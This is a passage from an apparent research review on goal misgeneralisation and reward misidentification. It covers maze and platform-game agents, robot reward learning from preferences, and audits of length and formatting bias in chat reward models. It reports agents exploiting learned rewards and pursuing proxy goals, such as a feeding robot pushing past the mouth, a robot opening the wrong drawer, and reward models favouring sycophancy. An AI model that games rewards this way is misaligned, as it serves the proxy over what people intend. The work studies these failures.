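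The experimenters also knew which regularity to break. Shah and colleagues point out that nobody can list beforehand everything that stays fixed during a training run, such as the absence of a pandemic. Some researchers therefore let an adversary choose the training levels, as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, or let the agent ask an expert when it is unsure.

### Keys, chests and an inconsistent value estimate

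In the coin and corner experiments, the proxy and the intended goal coincided perfectly in training, but another game shows that an agent can learn a proxy even when the match is imperfect. The agent walks through a maze that contains keys and chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward and an agent did well by seeking them out. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. There the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

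Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys because keys appear more often than rewards and are correlated with them. The same would hold for any useful intermediate step in a long task, which makes this the most worrying of their examples.

They also examined the CoinRun agent's own estimate of future reward. Their training method combines a "critic", which estimates value, with an "actor", which chooses moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned a proxy too, but a different one from the actor's. All 114 times the agent reached a permeable wall, it passed through, although its value estimate peaked just before the wall. A developer who used the critic's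 estimates to infer the agent's goal would have predicted that it would stop there. Presumably, an actor could also learn the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

### Following a bad leader and asking needless questions

Langosco and colleagues designed their tests to produce the failure. The agent that follows a partner through coloured spheres came instead from an earlier project on learning by imitation, and Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) say in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* that they didn't design its behaviour.

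In training, the partner sometimes left partway through, so the agent learned to remember the route as well as to follow. The agent earned rewards only for visiting the spheres, but it was also trained on a separate task of predicting the partner's location, which may have made the partner easier to track. Even when the agent followed a bad leader, it observed its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice that something was wrong. But following the partner had never led to a penalty in training, so the agent had no occasion to learn how to respond to one.

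In two smaller experiments by Shah and colleagues, the shift occurred without anyone changing the environment. In one, an agent earns points for apples, while monsters chase it and shields protect it. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. They had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so the training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

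In the other experiment, an agent that never stops learning earns points for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was unskilled, getting better at chopping always earned it more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the experimenters set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the forest never grew back. Continued feedback can correct a wrong goal, but the agent may do damage before that happens.

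Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it further. They gave it a prompt with ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none it still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The instructions had said that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables, but all ten examples were consistent with always asking at least one question, and none showed when to skip it. One could say more modestly that Gopher continued a pattern. It counts as goal misgeneralisation here because the definition requires only that the behaviour fit a goal.

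The definition of goal misgeneralisation is hard to apply outside a designed experiment. For example, InstructGPT, an early assistant trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative when it should have learned to be harmless, which would fit the definition. But its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also say their examples are weak evidence of how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice, since they built many of them to display it.

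### One procedure, different goals

In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. This suggests that the agent had learned to value a colour rather than a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this interpretation by training over 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original set-up. The game shrinks each image before the agent sees it, and in a sample of 100 levels this erased the red line about half the time but the yellow gem only about 20 per cent of the time. They therefore built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible, and most agents still preferred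 the yellow gem.

They propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red plus full green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using only the green grid. A red line doesn't show up in that grid, so this agent heads for the yellow gem, the only object it detects.

Replacing the red line with a green one tests this idea. An agent that relies on the green grid can now detect both objects, and many agents chose the green line over the yellow gem. Others still chose the gem, as expected of agents that rely on the red grid.

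The explanation is incomplete. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether the agents that favoured a green line over a red one also favoured the yellow gem over the red line. The relationship accounted for 56 per cent of the variation between agents. They also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red grid carries information, and expected them to generalise correctly. Given a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the experimenters don't know why.

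Their firmest finding is that chance affects which colour an agent comes to favour. Agents within each group differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Yet after training on the same yellow line, some favoured red lines, some green, and many had no strong preference. Most remained competent, so a test of skill wouldn't have distinguished them.

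Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A researcher who trained 100 agents would miss an outcome that rare about 82 per cent of the time, and developers of large models usually train only one. This gives some support to the idea that a training method can be indifferent between goals. At least in this maze, the random seed determined which goal an agent learned, rather than the method's own biases.

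### Agents with two stages of training

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages with different objectives, which raises the question of what happens to goals from an earlier stage. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze contained a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and a penalty of 0.1 for every other step.

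The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on a different red or black object. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. They left blue objects out of the second stage because they expected the results to mirror those for red objects.

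To measure preferences, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. The test set had 24 objects, including some in a new colour, green, and some in two new shapes, which gave 276 possible pairs. At 100 episodes per pair, each agent ran 27,600 episodes.

Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent. An agent might have favoured crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses. Brown and Young therefore checked whether a single score for each object could account for an agent's choices, using the same logistic formula as the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of these held-out pairs. This average excludes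 near-ties and covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature gives a measure of how much an agent values that feature. Several patterns emerged among the 108 agents:

- Shape generally counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest pull and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were black too. But there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects.
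- Early goals persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly favoured blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had never rewarded either.
- Existing values inhibited new ones. An agent that already valued red, and then trained on a red cross, came to value red even more and crosses much less than an agent that started with the red cross.
- The order of the two stages mattered when the two goals shared a feature, and had no strong effect otherwise.

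The preference for shape seems to contradict the yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this preference to a known bias of convolutional networks, the image-processing networks they used. But Langosco and colleagues' agents also had convolutional networks, so this bias can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also used different colours. Red, green and blue each occupy one grid of the image, which avoids the ambiguity that yellow creates. Whether an agent prefers colour or shape appears to depend on such details, and neither result supports a general rule.

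Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which is a weakness given what Ramanauskas and Şimşek found. A surprising preference in one agent could come from its training history or from luck. Brown and Young reply that their many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This argument is reasonable for the averages, which pool dozens of agents, but less convincing for individual cases such as the blue diamond.

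### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method called latent policy gradients, which replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. These numbers determine a value for each of the four colours and six shapes. An object's value v is the sum of its colour and shape values. If the maze contains only the goal, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v), where σ is the logistic function.

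Simulated training raises the quantity

J = p + τ × h(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second term, scaled by τ, is largest at p = 0.5 and stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. The slope of J with respect to v is (1 − τv) × p(1 − p), so training stops when v reaches 1/τ. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, which gives a final v of 1.43 and a p of 0.81.

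The agent's behaviour in new situations depends on how training divides this value between colour and shape. Each feature has a fitted strength, for example 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. In a simplified version of the method, each stage of training divides the gap between 1.43 and the goal's current value among the goal's features, in proportion to their strengths. The table shows the results when all values start at zero.

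| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.41 |

The first two rows reproduce the difference between the agents trained on a red cross and a red diamond. In the third row, the agent already values red at 0.81 when the second stage begins, so a red cross starts more than halfway to its final value. This leaves little to learn, and the cross shape gets a value of 0.41 instead of 0.95. The diamond's value stays at 0.63 because no diamond appears in the second stage. When the order of the stages is reversed, the diamond gets the lower value instead.

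Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young drew partly on the classic model of blocking.

The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another, and lets values start slightly below zero. It has 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young measure its error by the KL divergence between the predicted and observed outcomes. The average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for a guess that gives every outcome the same probability. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's behaviour gives an error of 0.125, the lowest possible for any method that adds up feature values, so the full method achieves about 89 per cent of the possible improvement over the equal-probability guess. In 88 per cent of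 clear-cut cases, it correctly identified which object an agent reached more often, or 79 per cent on a measure that excludes episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

The most useful test was whether the method extends to training histories unlike those used to fit it. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half that of the uniform guess. On the full data, the error rose to 0.204 for a version that uses only the last stage. A version that leaves out the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the original's. An agent's training history therefore matters a good deal in these mazes, but the order of the stages accounts for only a small part of the variation.

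The method requires a list, made in advance, of the features that could matter. Such a list is easy to write when every object is a coloured shape, but nobody has one for a chat assistant. Adding up feature values may also fail when features interact, for example when a property is good in one context and bad in another.

### Whether the goal is inside the agent

All of these goals are descriptions of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues propose making such descriptions precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. Either the agent is trying to reach some square, or it follows a fixed rule linking what is in front of it to its next move. In a grid world, the comparison gave a probability above 0.99 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random. But the researchers scripted these paths, and they say the calculation quickly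 becomes intractable in larger worlds. Even where the method works, it doesn't show what happens inside the network. Brown and Young's scores don't show this either, since a network that reacts more strongly to some images than to others could produce equally coherent choices.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so it is too simple to say that it just seeks the corner. Three measures of distance predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, and it was more likely to go for cheese that was close by.

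Eleven channels (grids of internal activity) about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used them, the researchers replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

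This is good evidence that the network contains a representation of a target that influences the agent's actions. But moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing the channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. The evidence for a representation of the corner is less clear, since adding a pattern of activity associated with the corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting the pattern didn't make it less likely.

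Representing the cheese's location is also not enough to meet Ngo and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a policy to choose its behaviour by predicting outcomes. The closest evidence of such prediction comes from a different agent, which plays a box-pushing game and was built without a planning component. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes, small models trained to read information out of a network's activity, that recover which squares the agent will move onto and which way it will push the boxes.

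In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied both approaches to a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they asked to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress from descriptions of games. If so, it resembles the keys-and-chests agent, except that it learned the proxy from text and was told the intended goal in the prompt.

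Arghal and colleagues also used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. The probes found the goal's approximate position, and 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. More than half of the apparent errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal, which behavioural tests alone could not have shown. The researchers had less success changing this information than reading it. Editing a single layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not alter the model's moves. Edits worked only when they covered all layers at once, and then only at the positions that held the grid or came just before the model gave its move.

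## Experiments with rewards learned from preferences

The agents in those mazes and platform games received the correct reward throughout training. When developers instead learn the reward from people's comparisons, they have no true reward to check it against. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a simulated task with a known reward. They hide that reward from the learner, use it to decide which of two attempts is better, and use it again at the end to score the result.

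### High test accuracy and failing robots

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested preference-based reward learning on simulated robot arms. One arm moves its tip to a target, another feeds a patient with a spoon, and a third scratches an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to get a mixture of good and bad attempts. Comparing every pair of 324 attempts gave 52,326 preferences. The researchers fitted a reward model to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a new policy on the model's scores for a million steps.

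| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate when trained on the learned reward | Success rate when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The held-out comparisons came from 60 attempts not used to train the reward model, which rules out simple overfitting. Tien and colleagues call this combination of low test error and bad behaviour under optimisation "reward misidentification". One would expect it if the error-regret mismatch that Fluri and colleagues proved possible also arises in ordinary training.

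A bad policy doesn't by itself show that the learned reward is bad, since reinforcement learning often fails even with a good reward. The researchers therefore used the learned reward to score both the policy trained on it and an expert policy. If training had merely failed to find good behaviour, the expert would have scored higher. Instead, the learned reward for feeding gave the trained policy 277 points and the expert 124, while the true reward gave them −27 and 129. The other two tasks showed the same reversal. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, the reward learned from the largest dataset gave the expert 816 and the trained policy 191, which suggests that the reward was roughly right and the reinforcement learning had failed.

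Let d be the position of the feeding robot's spoon relative to the patient's mouth, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the distance |d| grows, but the learned reward rose with d. These agree in front of the face, where −|d| equals d, and nearly all the training attempts approached from the front. When the spoon is 20 centimetres past the mouth, however, −|d| is −20 and d is +20, so the learned reward gave the robot an incentive to keep pushing past the mouth.

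More data of the same kind helped some tasks much more than others. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 0.057 to 0.603 for feeding, but only from 0.040 to 0.100 for reaching and from zero to 0.013 for scratching.

### What makes misidentification worse

The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Its reward model's inputs included the speeds of the joints, which don't affect the true reward but had a slight positive correlation with it in the training data, so the model gave speed a slight positive weight. That did little harm on the training attempts, where the arm seldom moved very fast. But reinforcement learning could make the arm move so fast that even a small weight on speed dominated the score. Removing such distractor features improved the policy greatly, and performance got worse almost linearly as more of them were left in.

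Removing distractors did not help the feeding robot, because its main error concerned a causal feature, the spoon's position. The reward model had learned the wrong relationship between that position and reward. Training a reward model only to ignore irrelevant properties would not correct this kind of error.

Tien and colleagues also simulated fallible judges. One chose at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and so mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs. Rewards learned from these labels had test accuracy at least as high as those learned from perfect labels, but the resulting policies did far worse. To see why, the researchers used EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of situations. Over the training data for the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels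 (0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away over the situations that the policies visited during reinforcement learning (0.164 against 0.130).

A larger reward model showed the same pattern. Its distance from the true reward was lower than a smaller model's on the training data (0.210 versus 0.233) but higher during reinforcement learning (0.707 versus 0.598). Extra capacity helped steadily only on the feeding task with the largest dataset.

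Hiding causal features reduced performance the most. When the reward model could not observe the food, the policy trained on it brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.3 per cent with full information. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, even though it could not observe the food either. The failure therefore arose because the reward model could not learn what the judge was responding to, not because the robot lacked information it needed to act well.

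Reward learning failed on the scratching task even with every causal feature visible, perfect labels and no distractors. A good scratch requires contact, movement since the last contact and limited force, and the network never combined these low-level inputs correctly. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added one input that recorded whether the robot had scratched. Supplying the relevant variables is evidently not enough if the model can't build the right concept from them.

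Two attempted repairs also failed. The researchers first penalised the policy for leaving the training distribution, but they estimated the KL divergence with a separate network, and the agent exploited that network's errors too. This is weaker evidence against the penalties used for chat assistants, because developers can calculate those directly from the probabilities of the trained and reference policies. The researchers also collected new preferences on the latest policy's behaviour over 50 rounds, but the policy still performed poorly even though the learned reward's test error stayed low.

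### Reward confusion in fixed datasets

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid-world tasks to study the problem when the learner has only a fixed set of recorded behaviour. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. If the agent walks straight to its goal and stops there, calm water looks like success, even though the water settles wherever the agent stops. In the other three tasks, the goal's position or colour is usually the same in training but varies in testing.

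The proposed fix, IMPEC, keeps several plausible versions of the reward model and selects the recorded attempt whose rank would most reduce the disagreement between them. It then requests comparisons with attempts already in an ordered list to find where the new one belongs. About seven error-free answers are enough to place an attempt in a list of 100, and its position then implies a preference between it and every other attempt on the list.

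On a task with lava to avoid, IMPEC's average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary preference learning. The ordinary method also varied much more between runs, because in some runs it learned to reward the spurious feature. IMPEC made little difference on the tasks of fetching a key and going to a door. Chen and colleagues used five runs per task and call their statistical evidence not particularly strong. They also kept the labels fairly clean, though one wrong answer can misplace an attempt and so generate many wrong preferences.

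Better questions help only if the recordings contain an attempt that separates the features. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes changing the scene instead. A robot had to learn a feature that depended on its distance from a laptop, but a cup stood nearby. From corrections to the robot's movements alone, none of the models identified the laptop as the relevant object. Once the data included moving the laptop away, a model that represents relations between objects learned a close approximation of the true feature.

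### Testing a reward on a new agent

Many preference-learning systems train the reward model and the agent together, and researchers then judge the reward model by how well that agent performs. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) instead froze the finished reward model and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This test matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward model with a more powerful agent, or who treats it as a record of what people want.

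The experiment used HalfCheetah, the task on which Tien and colleagues' larger datasets had produced a reasonable reward. Each run used 2,000 comparisons, but the original agent's practice varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. More practice made the original agent better and the new agents worse. This is probably because a skilled agent supplies mostly examples of good running, so the reward model's training data contain little of the clumsy movement with which every new agent starts. That movement is out of distribution for the reward model, which therefore gives beginners poor guidance.

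Reward learning failed in another way in a grid world with two rooms. The original agent stayed in the rewarded room, so the data covered little of the other one, and the reward model sometimes wrongly predicted high rewards there. McKinney and colleagues call these errors "reward delusions". With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse. With the average of five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original, because the networks rarely had the same delusions. The researchers warn that averaging networks and giving the original agent less practice may both fail at larger scales. In another small grid, extra practice did no comparable harm.

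Later experiments tracked the reward model's accuracy as the policy changed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, in a two-dimensional toy problem, accuracy fell quickly and true reward rose and then declined. Refitting the reward model with more weight on data typical of the current policy brought the agent close to the optimum in three rounds. *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) similarly reports that true success in a robot simulator stopped improving after about 300 updates and eventually fell, while the reward model kept classifying many failures as successes.

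A developer could catch that by monitoring true success. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that this check misses. They trained a robot to open the middle drawer using Robometer, a reward model that scores camera images against a written instruction. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1 per cent. Training on the simulator's record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

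Robometer looked accurate because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17 per cent of the initial failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance. This implies about 91 per cent for all the other failures. Optimisation makes an outcome more common when it scores higher than the attempts it replaces. Most of the replaced attempts were weak failures with low scores, so successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common.

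Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by re-rendering each attempt with all objects not named in the instruction returned to their original places. In these counterfactual examples, opening the wrong drawer no longer looks like progress. After training with the repaired reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9. On a physical arm, policies opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 per cent of trials before training, 24.2 per cent after training with the original reward, and 10.8 per cent after training with the repaired one.

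Test accuracy is still useful. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between a robot reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts and the performance of policies trained with that model. But even if accuracy is a good guide on average across reward models, an individual model can have a fault that its accuracy doesn't reveal, as happened with Robometer.

### Mistaking means for ends

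In these experiments, the judges' choices followed the true reward, with some noise. But people also choose things for what they lead to. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream for her health. An assistant that concludes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, although she would prefer a healthier ice cream.

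One might expect such a mistake to be fairly harmless, since the assistant would still do much of what Alice does. Their example shows that it can be disastrous. An agent moves between three states:

- In the common state it earns 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε.
- In the instrumental state it pays 1 per step, and it can stay there or move on.
- In the terminal state it earns a large reward M and then returns to the common state.

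If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, values chosen here for illustration, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, the best possible result. Staying in the instrumental state forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the learned reward gives the instrumental state 5 points. Staying there then earns 5 per step, while the full cycle earns (100 + 5)/102, or about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore never leaves that state.

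The error arises naturally if people's choices reflect value, meaning the reward they expect from a state onwards. Relative to the common state, the instrumental state has a value of about 97 and the terminal state about 99, because being one step from the prize is worth almost as much as the prize. Let the learned reward be a mixture,

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

With β = 0.03, the instrumental state scores 1.94 per step, while the full cycle scores only 1.00. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small β is, the agent will stay in the instrumental state if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

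They also show how a standard learning algorithm produces the mixture if people judge a short clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, while the algorithm assumes they consider only the rewards. When each comparison shows two single steps from the same starting point, the choices reveal only which end state has the higher value. With enough data, the algorithm then learns the value function as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a blend of the reward and the value function.

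The danger arises only when the agent can't often visit a highly rewarding state, while it can often visit one that is valuable but unrewarding. The video game Montezuma's Revenge has both kinds of state. In a 2018 study, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, where the learned reward was high. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, and the researchers doubt that real learned rewards fit the mixture formula exactly.

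The outcome also depends on how people choose. They may instead judge each decision by how far it falls short of the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when an algorithm wrongly treats these judgements as rewards. Staying in the instrumental state is a bad decision, so it would get a negative score. An agent that learned the scores exactly would therefore leave that state, but Marklund and colleagues report that agents that learned them only approximately did poorly in that paper's experiments.

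### How far synthetic judges resemble people

When the true reward is known, researchers can measure a policy's real performance, tell whether a failure comes from the reward or from reinforcement learning, and vary one cause of error at a time. The drawback is that the preferences come from a formula instead of a judge. The formula usually adds up the rewards in each clip and picks the clip with the larger total.

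People don't seem to choose between clips by summed reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) reports that regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions, predicts their choices better. The two measures favor different clips when the clip with more points contains worse decisions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that they could push people towards either measure by displaying it or by teaching people to calculate it. Training in summed reward carried over to a new game, but training in regret did not, perhaps because it was tiring. How people choose therefore depends partly on the interface.

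Some researchers make synthetic judges more realistic by adding errors to their labels. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes altering 16 or 28 per cent of the labels, far more than the 3 per cent that was enough to harm Tien and colleagues' policies. But people can also depart from the true reward systematically, and added noise imitates this less well than it imitates carelessness. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), for example, describes a study with five volunteers in which, for one type of comparison, most preferred the clip with the lower true return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy.

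Human and synthetic judges sometimes produce similar results in practice. In an eight-person study, *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports that people often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns, yet agents trained on human and simulated ratings performed almost equally well. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, collected crowdsourced feedback on 30 tasks and got results competitive with hand-designed rewards. But *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) reports that one established method did much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, so synthetic judges can change which method looks best. These studies measured ordinary task performance, so they don't show whether real judges would make reward misidentification more or less common.

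Language models now often judge answers in place of people, but how often they agree with people varies widely. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports that models predicted individual people's judgements of helpfulness 49.6 per cent of the time and of harmlessness 45.2 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Examples of the person's earlier judgements added only 1.4 and 2.8 points. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the majority verdict of three models matched that of three experts 69.2 per cent of the time. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports 97.5 per cent agreement over 2,830 pairs, but its judge had explicit written criteria and people rated one answer in each pair far above the other. Without such criteria, agreement is probably closer to the lower figures.

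## Measurements of spurious preferences in language-model reward models and deployed assistants

To test the reward model behind a chat assistant, researchers pick a property that should make little difference, such as an answer's length or its use of bullet points, and measure how scores vary with it. They do this because, unlike in a simulated task, there is no known true reward to compare the scores with. These audits examine reward models that developers actually use, but they depend on a judgement that the property shouldn't matter, which is sometimes open to dispute.

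### Correlation with the score and effect on the score

The claim that a reward model favours long answers can mean either that long answers get higher scores on average or that making an answer longer raises its score. The first could be true even if length itself had no effect on the score, if the long answers in the sample were more accurate.

Recent audits usually start from two 2023 studies. According to *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), Singhal and colleagues found that length correlates with people's choices in preference datasets. Sharma and colleagues found that preference models often score an answer that agrees with the user above a correct one. Researchers call this tendency to agree or flatter "sycophancy".

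A reward model can tend to score longer answers higher, even though padding a correct answer makes the model less likely to choose it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found an example in *One Bias After Another*, an audit of five reward models. One of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama), then led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Across the varied answers in that test, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length. But when the researchers had a language model pad correct answers to school maths problems from about 171 words to 477, several of the newer reward models, including Skywork-Llama, chose the correct answer over a wrong one less often.

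An older reward model, built on a network called DeBERTa, showed the familiar bias toward long answers on both measures. Its scores had a correlation of 0.61 with length, and it often picked the padded correct answers even though it did no better than chance on the unpadded ones. Fein and colleagues suggest that the newer models overcorrect because their developers curated the training data to remove this bias.

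### Rewriting an answer once, and then again

An auditor can measure the effect of a property by scoring each answer and a counterfactual copy of it, then averaging the difference over many answers. A language model usually writes the copies, and it rarely changes only the requested property.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem with a property that should have no effect: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each review so that it no longer started with a vowel and to change nothing else. In one example, the original review scored −7.6 and the rewrite scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling without being asked, so the 2-point difference does not show that starting with a vowel lowers the score.

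Their remedy is to rewrite the first rewrite and compare the two. GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, and this second rewrite, still free of typos, also scored −5.6, giving the correct effect of zero. Both texts have been through GPT-4o, so the other changes it tends to make affect both scores and cancel out. As the researchers added more typos, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further from zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

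Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The editor's side effects must not depend on the direction of the edit, and the reward model must add the contributions of the side effects and the target property without interaction. The first assumption is hard to satisfy for length, because an editor that lengthens an answer has to add something. If it adds a useful fact, the two versions differ in content as well as length, and a second rewrite won't remove that difference.

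When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models of the time, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in a plain comparison of averages. This suggests that length bias is smaller than commonly believed. They think that reports of the bias may mainly reflect the flaw in such comparisons, but that seems too strong as a general conclusion, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used the same double rewrites and still found that models preferred the wordier version 60.1 per cent of the time.

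### Effect sizes in recent audits

The effect of formatting on scores depends heavily on the question. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had three language models from different companies add or remove formatting, then scored the results with Skywork-Llama. They used 512 varied prompts and a narrower set of 64 requests for how-to guides. The table shows the average change in score when a feature is present.

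| Feature | Varied prompts | How-to requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +0.39 | +1.04 |
| Lists | +0.02 | +2.30 |
| Italics | −0.60 | −0.74 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 | −0.64 |
| Emoji | −2.20 | −1.48 |

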